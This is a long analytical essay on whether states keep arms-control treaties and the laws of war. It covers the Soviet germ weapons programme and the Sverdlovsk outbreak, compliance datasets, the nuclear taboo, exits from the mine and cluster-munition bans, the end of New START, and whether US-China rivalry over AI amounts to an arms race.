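At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, alongside laboratories in the ministries of defence, health and agriculture. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were ready to make thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. The programme was to use genetic engineering to produce germs that resisted antibiotics and vaccines.

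The survival reading does not explain this well. The Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity with the United States by then and had less reason to fear destruction than at any earlier time in the Cold War. None of its germ weapons could reach the American mainland apart from Alaska, so they would have been for use in Europe or against China. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports a theory, taken from a history of the programme, that the Soviets meant them for sabotage or terrorism.

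Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points to the people who stood to benefit from the decision. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind the West, and leading scientists played "the military card" to get money for genetic engineering. The documents behind the decision are still secret, so this explanation is partly inference, but it fits Legro's argument about military organisations in the Second World War.

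### The wind at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, and the United States raised the matter with Moscow in 1980. The Soviet military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the health authorities might have saved more people if they had known.

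Meselson spent years asking to investigate. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had treated the victims came to the United States and described 96 cases, most of them intestinal, as expected from bad meat. He and several colleagues found the account plausible but wanted more evidence, and in 1992 and 1993 they were able to look for it in Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) explains how they worked without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They used a list the Russian government had drawn up to compensate families, the names on gravestones, notes pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives.

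Investigators tabulated 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They knew both the home and workplace of 66 of the 77, and marked where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had probably been within a strip about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip.

The next step was to find the date. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended classes for army reservists inside the strip, beginning on Monday 2 April. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. Records from the nearby airport showed that between those dates the wind had blown along the strip only on the Monday, and that it rarely did so during the rest of the month. Further south, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, one of them 50 kilometres from the laboratory.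 Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases lay along the path of the wind.

This is about as good as evidence from outside a secret programme can get, and it came 15 years after the event. The map showed where the spores came from, but it did not prove a breach of the convention because it couldn't show what the army wanted them for. Officials at the laboratory said they had been working on a vaccine, and the convention allows a state to keep germs for protective purposes.

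In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British officials pressed Moscow to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, describes papers in which the leadership debated how to keep up the deception.

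In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, and that May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had "admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin promised to end the programme, but Leitenberg says that he left the officers who ran it in their jobs. Russia never opened its three main military laboratories to outsiders.

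The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to avoid acting on violations to protect negotiations. The private complaints of 1990 and 1991 fit this argument, because Western governments wanted Gorbachev's help with German reunification and with cutting nuclear weapons, and did not want to humiliate him. The long public quarrel over Krasnoyarsk fits less well. There the Americans had photographs, and the Soviets eventually gave way.

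### What Moscow believed about the Americans

The Soviets may have thought they were only keeping up with the United States. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence about American chemical and germ weapons. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling the Soviets that the United States had a secret germ programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion of its own germ programme.

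Leitenberg calls the deception "incomprehensibly foolish". His history of the Soviet programme, written with Zilinskas, says the deception may have reinforced an existing belief that the Americans had never stopped, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In testimony two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both may be true, since the belief could have helped scientists and officers justify their work without persuading the Politburo to order it.

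Ken Alibek, deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he sincerely believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found only disused buildings and ordinary laboratories. But the Soviets had begun work on germ weapons in 1928, when neither the United States nor Germany had a programme. In the twenty years after 1971, their intelligence services never found a place where the Americans could have been hiding a programme. The Central Committee papers of 1986 to 1992 that historians have obtained do not mention the American deception. If the leaders believed the Americans were cheating, they ignored negative evidence, as the US Air Force had over the missile gap.

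If Soviet leaders were in a trust dilemma and misjudged the Americans, inspecting American laboratories might have reassured them, as it eventually reassured Alibek. If they wanted the weapons anyway, only inspections of Soviet laboratories would have helped, and they would have refused those. The evidence favours the second explanation, but not by enough to settle the matter while the decision papers remain closed.

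In 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the Biological Weapons Convention, mainly to protect the secrets of its own research into defences against germ weapons. It considered inspectors the greater risk, even though the exposure of Biopreparat had just shown how much a state could hide under a treaty without them.

### When a weapon looks like an ordinary product

A vaccine plant and a germ weapons plant can use the same fermenters. Nearly every military technology has some civilian use, but this has not stopped states from limiting warships or rockets. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), therefore ask whether an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and businesses use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes many other secrets if the technology is widely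 used.

| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: easiest to limit | Warships, aircraft: possible with spying or restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear materials: possible with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: a "dead zone" |

The classification can change as a technology develops. In the early 1960s the Soviets used the same boosters and similar pads to launch missiles and space rockets. By the 1970s their missiles sat in silos at isolated bases, while space rockets stood above ground at well-known launch centres. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation made missiles easier to limit, independently of any improvement in the satellites that photographed them.

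Early satellites did a few distinct jobs, but later spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach to wreck it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, but the Americans refused. Both militaries also increasingly depended on satellites, so neither side wanted the other's inspectors near its own. The talks failed each time, even as the two governments agreed on detailed inspections for missiles.

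Civilian and military nuclear programs are also hard to tell apart, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. But most countries accepted inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the nuclear industry's isolation, which lets inspectors examine an enrichment plant closely while learning very little about the country's army.

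Vaynman and Volpe's study covers 24 technologies, which is more systematic than picking a few famous treaties, but they classified each one knowing how the negotiations had turned out. Biotechnology is the hardest case. They put it in the dead zone, where agreements should fail, yet governments did agree on the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for their theory because nobody could verify compliance. That fairly describes what went wrong, but it means that both a missing treaty and a broken one confirm the theory.

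They also place AI in the dead zone. In their view, military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, and an inspector could tell them apart only by seeing inside software that a country also uses for much else. They suggest that states with such technologies try to agree on how they use them instead of on what each may build or possess. Other states can then see a violation by its effects, without inspectors, but only after it has done its damage.

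## Evidence on whether the rules of war are kept, 1991 to 2026

Ypres, Dresden and Sverdlovsk are famous because something terrible happened there, while a small war in which both armies fed their prisoners gets little attention. A history based on famous cases therefore probably makes the rules look weaker than they are. In the 2000s several political scientists tried to avoid this bias by coding every war between states over a long period and asking what set apart the armies that kept the rules. Three of their studies, published in 2006 and 2007, seem to contradict each other.

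### Who kills civilians

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, estimated how many enemy civilians each side killed on purpose in every interstate war from 1900 to 2003. States that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer than states that had not. This was also true when both sides had joined, and among democracies. Ethnic and religious differences between the enemies did not explain the killing either.

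Valentino and colleagues found that states killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars and in wars for expansive aims. They infer that governments attack civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or cripple the enemy's war production. The results held when they excluded the two world wars.

The main weakness is the imprecise death counts. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War*, a review of a later book on the subject, notes that historians know the military deaths of the First World War only to the nearest million, and the civilian deaths even less precisely. Researchers then have to divide those deaths into deliberate and accidental ones. These uncertainties can hide a modest effect, so the failure to find one is weaker evidence than it seems. For much of the period, the treaties also barely covered some of the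 deadliest methods, including aerial bombing.

*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) goes back further, to 1816, and records, yes or no, whether a state targeted civilians. *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), a post by the political scientist Charli Carpenter on the blog Duck of Minerva, reuses the data and lists what counted as targeting civilians: bombarding cities indiscriminately, starving them by siege or blockade, massacring people, or driving them from their homes.

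This was more likely when a government was desperate to win a long war of attrition and to stop losing its own soldiers. It was also more likely when a government planned to annex territory, because the people living there might resist at the time and rebel later.

Desperation is broader than the threat to survival that one reading of the proverb requires. A government can be desperate to cut its losses when nobody threatens its existence, as the United States was over Japan in 1945. Annexation has even less to do with fear, since the side that plans to keep the land is usually the stronger one. Downes's evidence therefore supports the idea that states break rules under strategic pressure, but gives much less support to the idea that they do so only in mortal danger.

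In *Restraint or Propellant?*, a study of wars from 1900 to 2003, Downes found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. In wars of attrition, they killed about as many as autocracies, perhaps more. His book *Targeting Civilians in War* also covers the American-led wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, in which civilians died but were not the target. He attributes this to quick victories over much weaker opponents, which let democracies win without giving up their principles. If he is right, the good conduct of 1991 is weak evidence of how the same armies would behave in a long war against an equal.

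A yes-or-no measure also has a drawback, because it counts the siege of one town the same as the firebombing of Japan. Downes also left out states he judged unable to kill civilians. Valentino and colleagues, whose results on democracy differ from his, included them because they thought such a judgment was hard to make objectively.

### Nine subjects instead of one

James Morrow, a game theorist, studied much more than the killing of civilians. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes a dataset that scores how each pair of enemies in a war treated each other on nine subjects, including prisoners, gas, bombing, the wounded and conduct at sea. It covers wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Coders scored how serious and how frequent each state's breaches were, then combined the scores into four levels.

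| Level | Meaning | Share of 947 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | No breaches reported | 41% |
| High | Minor breaches, or major ones that were infrequent | 32% |
| Low | Frequent major breaches, but the rule still had some effect | 21% |
| None | Major breaches so common that the rule had lapsed | 6% |

*The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of Morrow's book (2009), reports that states at war kept the rule or came close in nearly three-quarters of the cases with usable evidence. Taken at face value, this refutes the sweeping claim that states do not keep the rules of war. But each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one subject, so a brief border war in which nobody used gas counts for as much as the German treatment of Soviet prisoners.

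Enemies tended to behave alike. Out of 1,066 comparisons, the two sides were at the same level in 580 (54 percent) and within one level of each other in 990 (93 percent). If each side's conduct had nothing to do with the other's, the shares in the table imply that about a third of the pairs would match and about three-quarters would fall within one level. The pattern is clear, but it is far from tit for tat. Morrow also controlled for the subject, since enemies might match only because gas is rarely used and looting is common in any war.

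Ratifying a treaty, meaning formally consenting to be bound by it, made little difference by itself. When both sides had ratified, however, each responded more strongly to the other's serious violations, by between 28 and 162 percent depending on the comparison, and full compliance was somewhat more common. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) adds that ratification was a sign that a democracy meant to comply, but was no guide to the intentions of other states. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all, partly because they carried out most of the big bombing campaigns and there was no treaty on bombing to ratify.

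Compliance depended most on the subject of the rule. States kept the rules on chemical and biological weapons best, followed by those on ceasefires, conduct at sea, bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and, last, civilians. Compliance was about one level lower on the four-level scale for the rules on civilians than for those on chemical and biological weapons. Morrow's explanation is that a soldier can only fire gas shells if his commanders supply them, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a surrendering soldier. When individuals break a rule against orders, the enemy can't easily tell whether their government has abandoned it, and this leads to unplanned reprisals.

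Legro's study of the Second World War, which covered three of the same subjects, attributed the differences to military culture. Morrow (2014), in *Assessing Variation across Issues*, accepts that culture matters but argues that law helped to form it. The high rank of conduct at sea is a little surprising, since submarines sank liners without warning in both world wars. The ranking is probably another effect of weighting every pair of enemies equally.

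Morrow also tested the belief that it is losing states that turn to forbidden methods. Losing lowered compliance, but what the rule covered had a larger effect. His model predicted that when the first breach comes late in a war, the winning side is more likely to commit it, because a breach can make continued fighting worse for the enemy and the winner has less to fear from retaliation. Chilton reports in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the finished book, that the evidence supported this prediction. The finding fits poorly with the survival reading, under which late breaches would come from the losers.

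Morrow admits that missing evidence is an immense problem, because people who commit atrocities tend to hide them. When he had no information on a state's conduct in some area, he entered a standard score, though he reports similar results when he leaves those cases out. Each score covers a whole war, so the scores don't show which side broke a rule first and which was responding.

### How both can be right

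Valentino and colleagues studied the treatment of civilians, where Morrow found the worst record of compliance. Any soldier can break the rule on civilians, and the victims can seldom retaliate, so under Morrow's theory a treaty should do little to protect them. The study by Valentino and colleagues has no results on the rules about prisoners or gas, so much of the apparent contradiction between the two sets of findings disappears.

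Counting deaths can also hide restraint that would be visible if we counted cases. Suppose ten armies have joined a treaty and ten have not. The outsiders kill 2,000 civilians each, nine of the members kill 1,000 each, and the tenth member kills a million. The members' average is then about fifty times as high, although the treaty may have halved the killing in nine cases out of ten. Valentino and colleagues used logarithms to keep a few huge massacres from dominating the results, but the restraint would still be hidden here. In powers of ten, the members average (9 × 3 + 6)/10, or 3.3, and so do the outsiders, so the treaty would appear to have had no effect. Counting cases is the better way to find out whether rules change how most armies behave, but finding out whether they save lives requires counting the dead.

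A harder problem for every comparison between members and outsiders is that states choose which treaties to join, and may join only those they expect to keep. Suppose that, with or without a treaty, 60 humane states would treat prisoners well 80 percent of the time and 40 harsh states 30 percent of the time. If 50 humane states and 10 harsh ones join, members treat prisoners well 72 percent of the time and outsiders 43 percent. The 29-point difference would look like an effect of the treaty, even though the treaty changed no state's behavior.

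von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, raised this problem by re-examining a well-known study of states' promises to the International Monetary Fund. Beth Simmons, who had written that study, and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can do both jobs, attracting states that already mean to comply and then holding them to it.

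Morrow sees self-selection as part of how the law works. If ratifying signals to an enemy that a state intends to keep the rule, the enemy has a reason to keep it too, even if the treaty changed nobody's intentions. Selection of this kind should also make treaties look more effective than they are, so it cannot explain why Valentino and colleagues found no effect. An opposite bias could explain it, for instance if states that expected terrible wars were more eager to join, or if states outside the treaty copied the members' behaviour.

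German camps in the Second World War show how hard it is to separate the causes. According to Chilton, about 4 percent of prisoners from the Western powers died in them, compared with 57 percent of Soviet prisoners, or more than three million people. Reciprocity predicts this difference, because Germany and the Western powers had ratified the convention on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not. But two weeks before the invasion began, when it had no Soviet conduct to retaliate for, the German army ordered its troops to shoot captured Soviet political officers. Reciprocity may well explain why most British prisoners survived, but it does not seem enough to explain what happened in the east, where the German government regarded the population as racially inferior and planned to let millions starve.

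Appel and Prorok (2018) found that in the wars of 1900 to 2003, states killed fewer civilians when more of their allies and trading partners had ratified treaties that forbid this. They think governments hold back because they expect those partners to punish them, much as Germany restrained its submarines in 1916 to keep the United States out of the war. Their data show which partners had ratified the treaties, but not whether governments worried about how those partners would react.

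### Since the datasets ended

Little of this evidence comes from the period since 1991. Almost every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so an enemy can no longer infer much from ratification, and wars within states have become more common than wars between them. For both reasons, Chilton suspects that Morrow's book explains the last century better than it will explain this one.

Carpenter's rough calculation from Downes's data suggests a more hopeful trend: accidental deaths made up 17 percent of civilian deaths in wars between 1823 and 1900, and 59 percent in wars after 1990. Carpenter concludes that deliberate killing is falling partly because the law is working. But few wars between states took place after 1990, and several were one-sided, which Downes thinks made restraint easy.

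Geneva Academy's *New IHL in Focus Report* covers 23 armed conflicts between July 2024 and December 2025, documents widespread and often systematic war crimes, and warns that the law of war is "close to breaking point". Dawan Africa's *International humanitarian law at breaking point* gives details, including 2,514 reported civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025, 70 percent more than in 2023, and gang rapes in Sudan after rebels took the city of El Fasher. Because the Geneva Academy survey sets out to record the most serious violations, it doesn't measure how often armies comply and can't be used to test Morrow's percentages. Many of the worst offenders it describes are also militias, which can't ratify treaties.

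### The nuclear taboo

No state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, so statistics are no help in studying restraint in their use. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, although none of these enemies had any. In her account, the public came to see such weapons as illegitimate after 1945, and officials later did too. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they somehow had to destroy the "tabu" around atomic weapons, which suggests that it constrained them.

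A taboo in the strict sense is a prohibition so settled that nobody seriously considers breaking it. The Korean War does not meet that standard, because Eisenhower's government repeatedly considered using nuclear weapons. There are also other possible explanations for non-use. The nuclear-armed Soviet Union backed North Korea and North Vietnam, and American planners often had trouble finding suitable targets. In 1991 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, learned from a staff study that destroying a single Iraqi armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. He had the study destroyed. His reaction suggests a taboo, but the finding also seems a good military reason not to use the weapons. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call non-use a "tradition", which leaders follow largely because breaking it would ruin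 their reputation and encourage others to break it too.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the nuclear taboo on the American public in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Respondents read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria and chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on it. In the story, both strikes would kill about the same number of civilians. The experimenters varied only the conventional strike's chance of success.

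*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) uses a scenario modelled on the end of the war with Japan. Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can order a march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrender.

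| Scenario | Respondents who preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Syria: both strikes 90% likely to succeed | 19% |
| Syria: nuclear 90%, conventional 70% | 39% |
| Syria: nuclear 90%, conventional 45% | 51% |
| Iran: bomb kills 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Iran: bomb kills 2 million civilians | 48% |

When the alternative to the march was a conventional air raid on Mashhad that would also kill 100,000 civilians, 67 percent preferred the raid. The use of a nuclear weapon therefore put off roughly one respondent in nine. Most of those who opposed the strike in Syria seem to have worried that it would set a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies, which is a practical objection and hardly a sign that they found the strike unthinkable.

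Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino later put similar questions to people in Britain, France and Israel, and concluded that Americans were not unusual. Other replications found more resistance. Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran scenario in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and prompted some respondents to think about law and ethics. Support for the bombing fell, and most people agreed that it was wrong to target civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in 2021 that support also fell when respondents read more about what a nuclear explosion does to people. The original percentages therefore depend a good deal on what respondents are told and asked to think about.

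The survey answers also come from people who were guaranteed that the bomb would work and offered only two options. A cabinet has no such guarantee, has more options, and has to live with the consequences. Reid Pauly examined records of war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War, and found the players very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The surveys do undermine the idea that voters would reliably stop a president who wanted to use them. If leaders hold back, it is more likely because of their own scruples, their advisers or their fear of what other states would do.

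In the autumn of 2022 the Russian army lost ground in Ukraine, a country without nuclear weapons. President Vladimir Putin had hinted several times that he might use them, but he did not. American officials had threatened catastrophic consequences if he did, and in November Xi Jinping, the leader of China, on which Russia depended for trade, spoke out against nuclear threats. Russia's survival was never in question, and it is not clear what it would have gained by using a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. Almost any theory would have predicted restraint, so we cannot use this case to judge which theory is right.

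### Leaving the bans on mines and cluster munitions

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which go on killing farmers and children for decades after a war. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does the same for weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area, many of which fail to explode on landing. Russia, China and the United States never joined either treaty, so neither is a bargain between rivals. The countries on Russia's border that did join were holding back without a matching commitment from Russia. Finland, for example, joined the mine ban in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines.

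Five countries stayed in the mine ban when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 but left it after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Before those withdrawals, Lithuania had become the first country to leave the ban on cluster munitions.

| State | Treaty | Notice given | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
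| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased and that their soldiers needed more freedom in choosing weapons. They promised to keep observing the rest of the law of war. Lithuania had made much the same argument about cluster munitions, which Russia was using in Ukraine. The Finnish prime minister, Petteri Orpo, called Russia a long-term danger to Europe but said that Finland faced no immediate military threat.

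The withdrawals from the mine ban fit the survival reading better than most of the cases from the world wars do. The states that left are those closest to Russia, the invasion of Ukraine is separate evidence that their fear was real, and countries further away stayed. But Norway, which also borders Russia, kept to the ban and argued that weakening the stigma against mines would be a mistake, and more than 160 states remained members. Orpo's remark also suggests that states can abandon a promise out of a fear much milder than that of imminent destruction.

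All five also left through the treaty's withdrawal procedure, with public votes in parliament and six months' notice. They gave up restraint in building, since they can now make and stockpile mines, but withdrawing did not involve laying any. In Jervis's terms, a minefield is about as purely defensive as a weapon can be because it cannot cross a border, so Russia has little reason to respond with a build-up. The danger is mostly to people who will live near any mines that are laid.

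Ukraine had far more reason to be afraid, and stayed a member for more than three years of full-scale war. It did not fully keep the rule: Human Rights Watch reported early in 2023 that Ukrainian rockets had scattered anti-personnel mines around the town of Izium while Russian troops held it. In 2025 Ukraine decided to withdraw, but under the convention, a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. Ukraine therefore announced in July that it was suspending the convention, a step the text does not mention, and several members objected. The convention's drafters evidently expected states to want to leave when the rule mattered most, but the withdrawal clause delayed Ukraine very little.

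### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed up to eighteen inspections a year, and the two governments exchanged data on their forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) stresses that such treaties rest on physical measurements that experts on either side can check. The inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022.

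In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, but Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. He complained that the West wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia and had helped Ukraine attack Russian nuclear bomber bases, and he called it absurd to let American inspectors into those same bases. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in reprisal, but offered to share it again if Russia returned to compliance.

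The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so neither side had to break it or withdraw. It allowed only one five-year extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides observe the limits for another year. President Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but no agreement followed, and in January he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." He wanted a better treaty that would include China, but the Chinese government refused to join talks while its arsenal was so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

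For the first time since 1972, apart from gaps between agreements, no treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. Later that February, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The United States has 400 land-based missiles that carry one warhead each, and many could carry more. Neither country will have inspectors in place to see whether the other starts loading extra warheads.

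## Whether rivalry over AI fits the pattern of past arms races

In 2018 Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, said there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it". Two years later the US Air Force's head of procurement warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Whether the term fits matters because the treaties and broken promises of the last century are a guide to AI only if states compete over it much as they did in past arms races.

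The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes both men and argues that rivalry over AI does not fit the pattern of past arms races. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which an arms race needs two states of roughly comparable strength whose defence policies depend closely on each other. The rivalry, rather than domestic factors, must also be making both states' military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10 percent, which can reach 20 or 25.

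Scharre accepted that the United States and China might meet the other conditions but thought they clearly did not meet the one on spending. The best estimate he had put American spending on military AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget.

### The spending test in 2026

The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests a far larger sum, $102.5 billion, for AI and autonomous systems. This is about 7 percent of the total $1.45 trillion request. Drones, defences against drones, and the supply network and people to operate them would get $53.6 billion, and government-owned computing infrastructure for AI would get $46 billion.

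If the Pentagon spent all of this in one year, its AI budget would have grown by about 54 percent a year since 2020. But a budget analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* says the Pentagon would spread the drone money over five years. Spreading the whole $102.5 billion over five years would reduce the growth to about 22 percent a year, which still meets Wallace's criterion. The comparison is rough because the 2020 figure covered AI research, while the new one includes interceptors and shipping containers.

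Congress may not provide the money. All of it depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The committee bills reviewed in August by McDougal (2026, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*) left it out. In October the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still asking for about $50 billion for autonomous systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). He called it a one-time investment, which would produce a jump in spending rather than the sustained growth that Wallace had in mind.

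Wallace's test also applies to total military spending, and to both rivals. The first two rows below are adjusted for inflation and use figures from SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets. The other two use the naval budgets given earlier for the dreadnought race and are not adjusted for inflation.

| | Average growth a year |
|---|---|
| United States, all military spending, 2016–2025 | 1.2% |
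| China, all military spending, 2016–2025 | 5.5% |
| Britain, naval spending, 1905–1914 | 4.7% |
| Germany, naval spending, 1905–1914 | 8.0% |

American military spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because the United States gave less military aid to Ukraine, while Chinese spending rose by 7.4 percent. So by Wallace's test the two countries were not in an arms race up to 2025. But the dreadnought race, which Scharre names as a classic example, would also fall short of the test's threshold of 10 percent a year, at least on average and counting only navies. Because the test has trouble with such a well-known arms race, it can't settle much about AI.

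The Pentagon's comptroller described the full request for 2027 as a 42 percent increase, according to Janes. Without the reconciliation money, the committee bills would still raise American defence spending by about 9 percent over the 2026 total, before adjusting for inflation. China announced a 7 percent increase in its defence budget for 2026, also before inflation.

China publishes no figure for its spending on military AI. *The AI race* (2026), a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, mentions a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The requests show that the military wants AI, but they don't show how fast its spending is growing. The United States is asking for money on the scale of an arms race in military AI, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether China is doing the same.

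### A technology race with an arms race inside it

Scharre's second objection, which applies even if budgets grow, was that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. A country may gain more military power from a richer economy than from any particular use of AI in war. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. The spread of steam engines helped decide many wars, but it is not usually called an arms race.

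*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works tend to reject "arms race" as a name for AI competition as a whole and to prefer "technology race", but they accept that a technology race could include an arms race in military uses. Some draw on other rivalries, such as the space race, in which prestige was a major goal.

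The distinction affects what restraint is possible. Two governments could limit autonomous weapons and keep competing to build better general models, much as the naval powers limited battleships and kept building merchant ships. But if the danger comes from the general models, an agreement about weapons would not address it. Most argument about racing since 2024 concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

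### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, and wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024).

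For such dominance over a nuclear power, a state would need a way to escape retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe some possibilities. AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, or find every mobile missile launcher. It might also make possible a missile defence that stops whatever survives a first strike. They add that superintelligence would speed up all later military research, so a small lead could grow into one as overwhelming as that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta.)

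If this is right, a state that holds back while a rival races could lose its independence. Advocates of racing think some state will build superintelligence anyway, and that it would be naive to trust a promise from China not to build it. Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

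In response to the worry that hurried AI will be unsafe, Aschenbrenner argues that a country with "a healthy lead" can use some of it, for instance, to pause for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, which a country level with its rival cannot do. He adds that the United States, once ahead, could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who oppose racing, quote this argument at length in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

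In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

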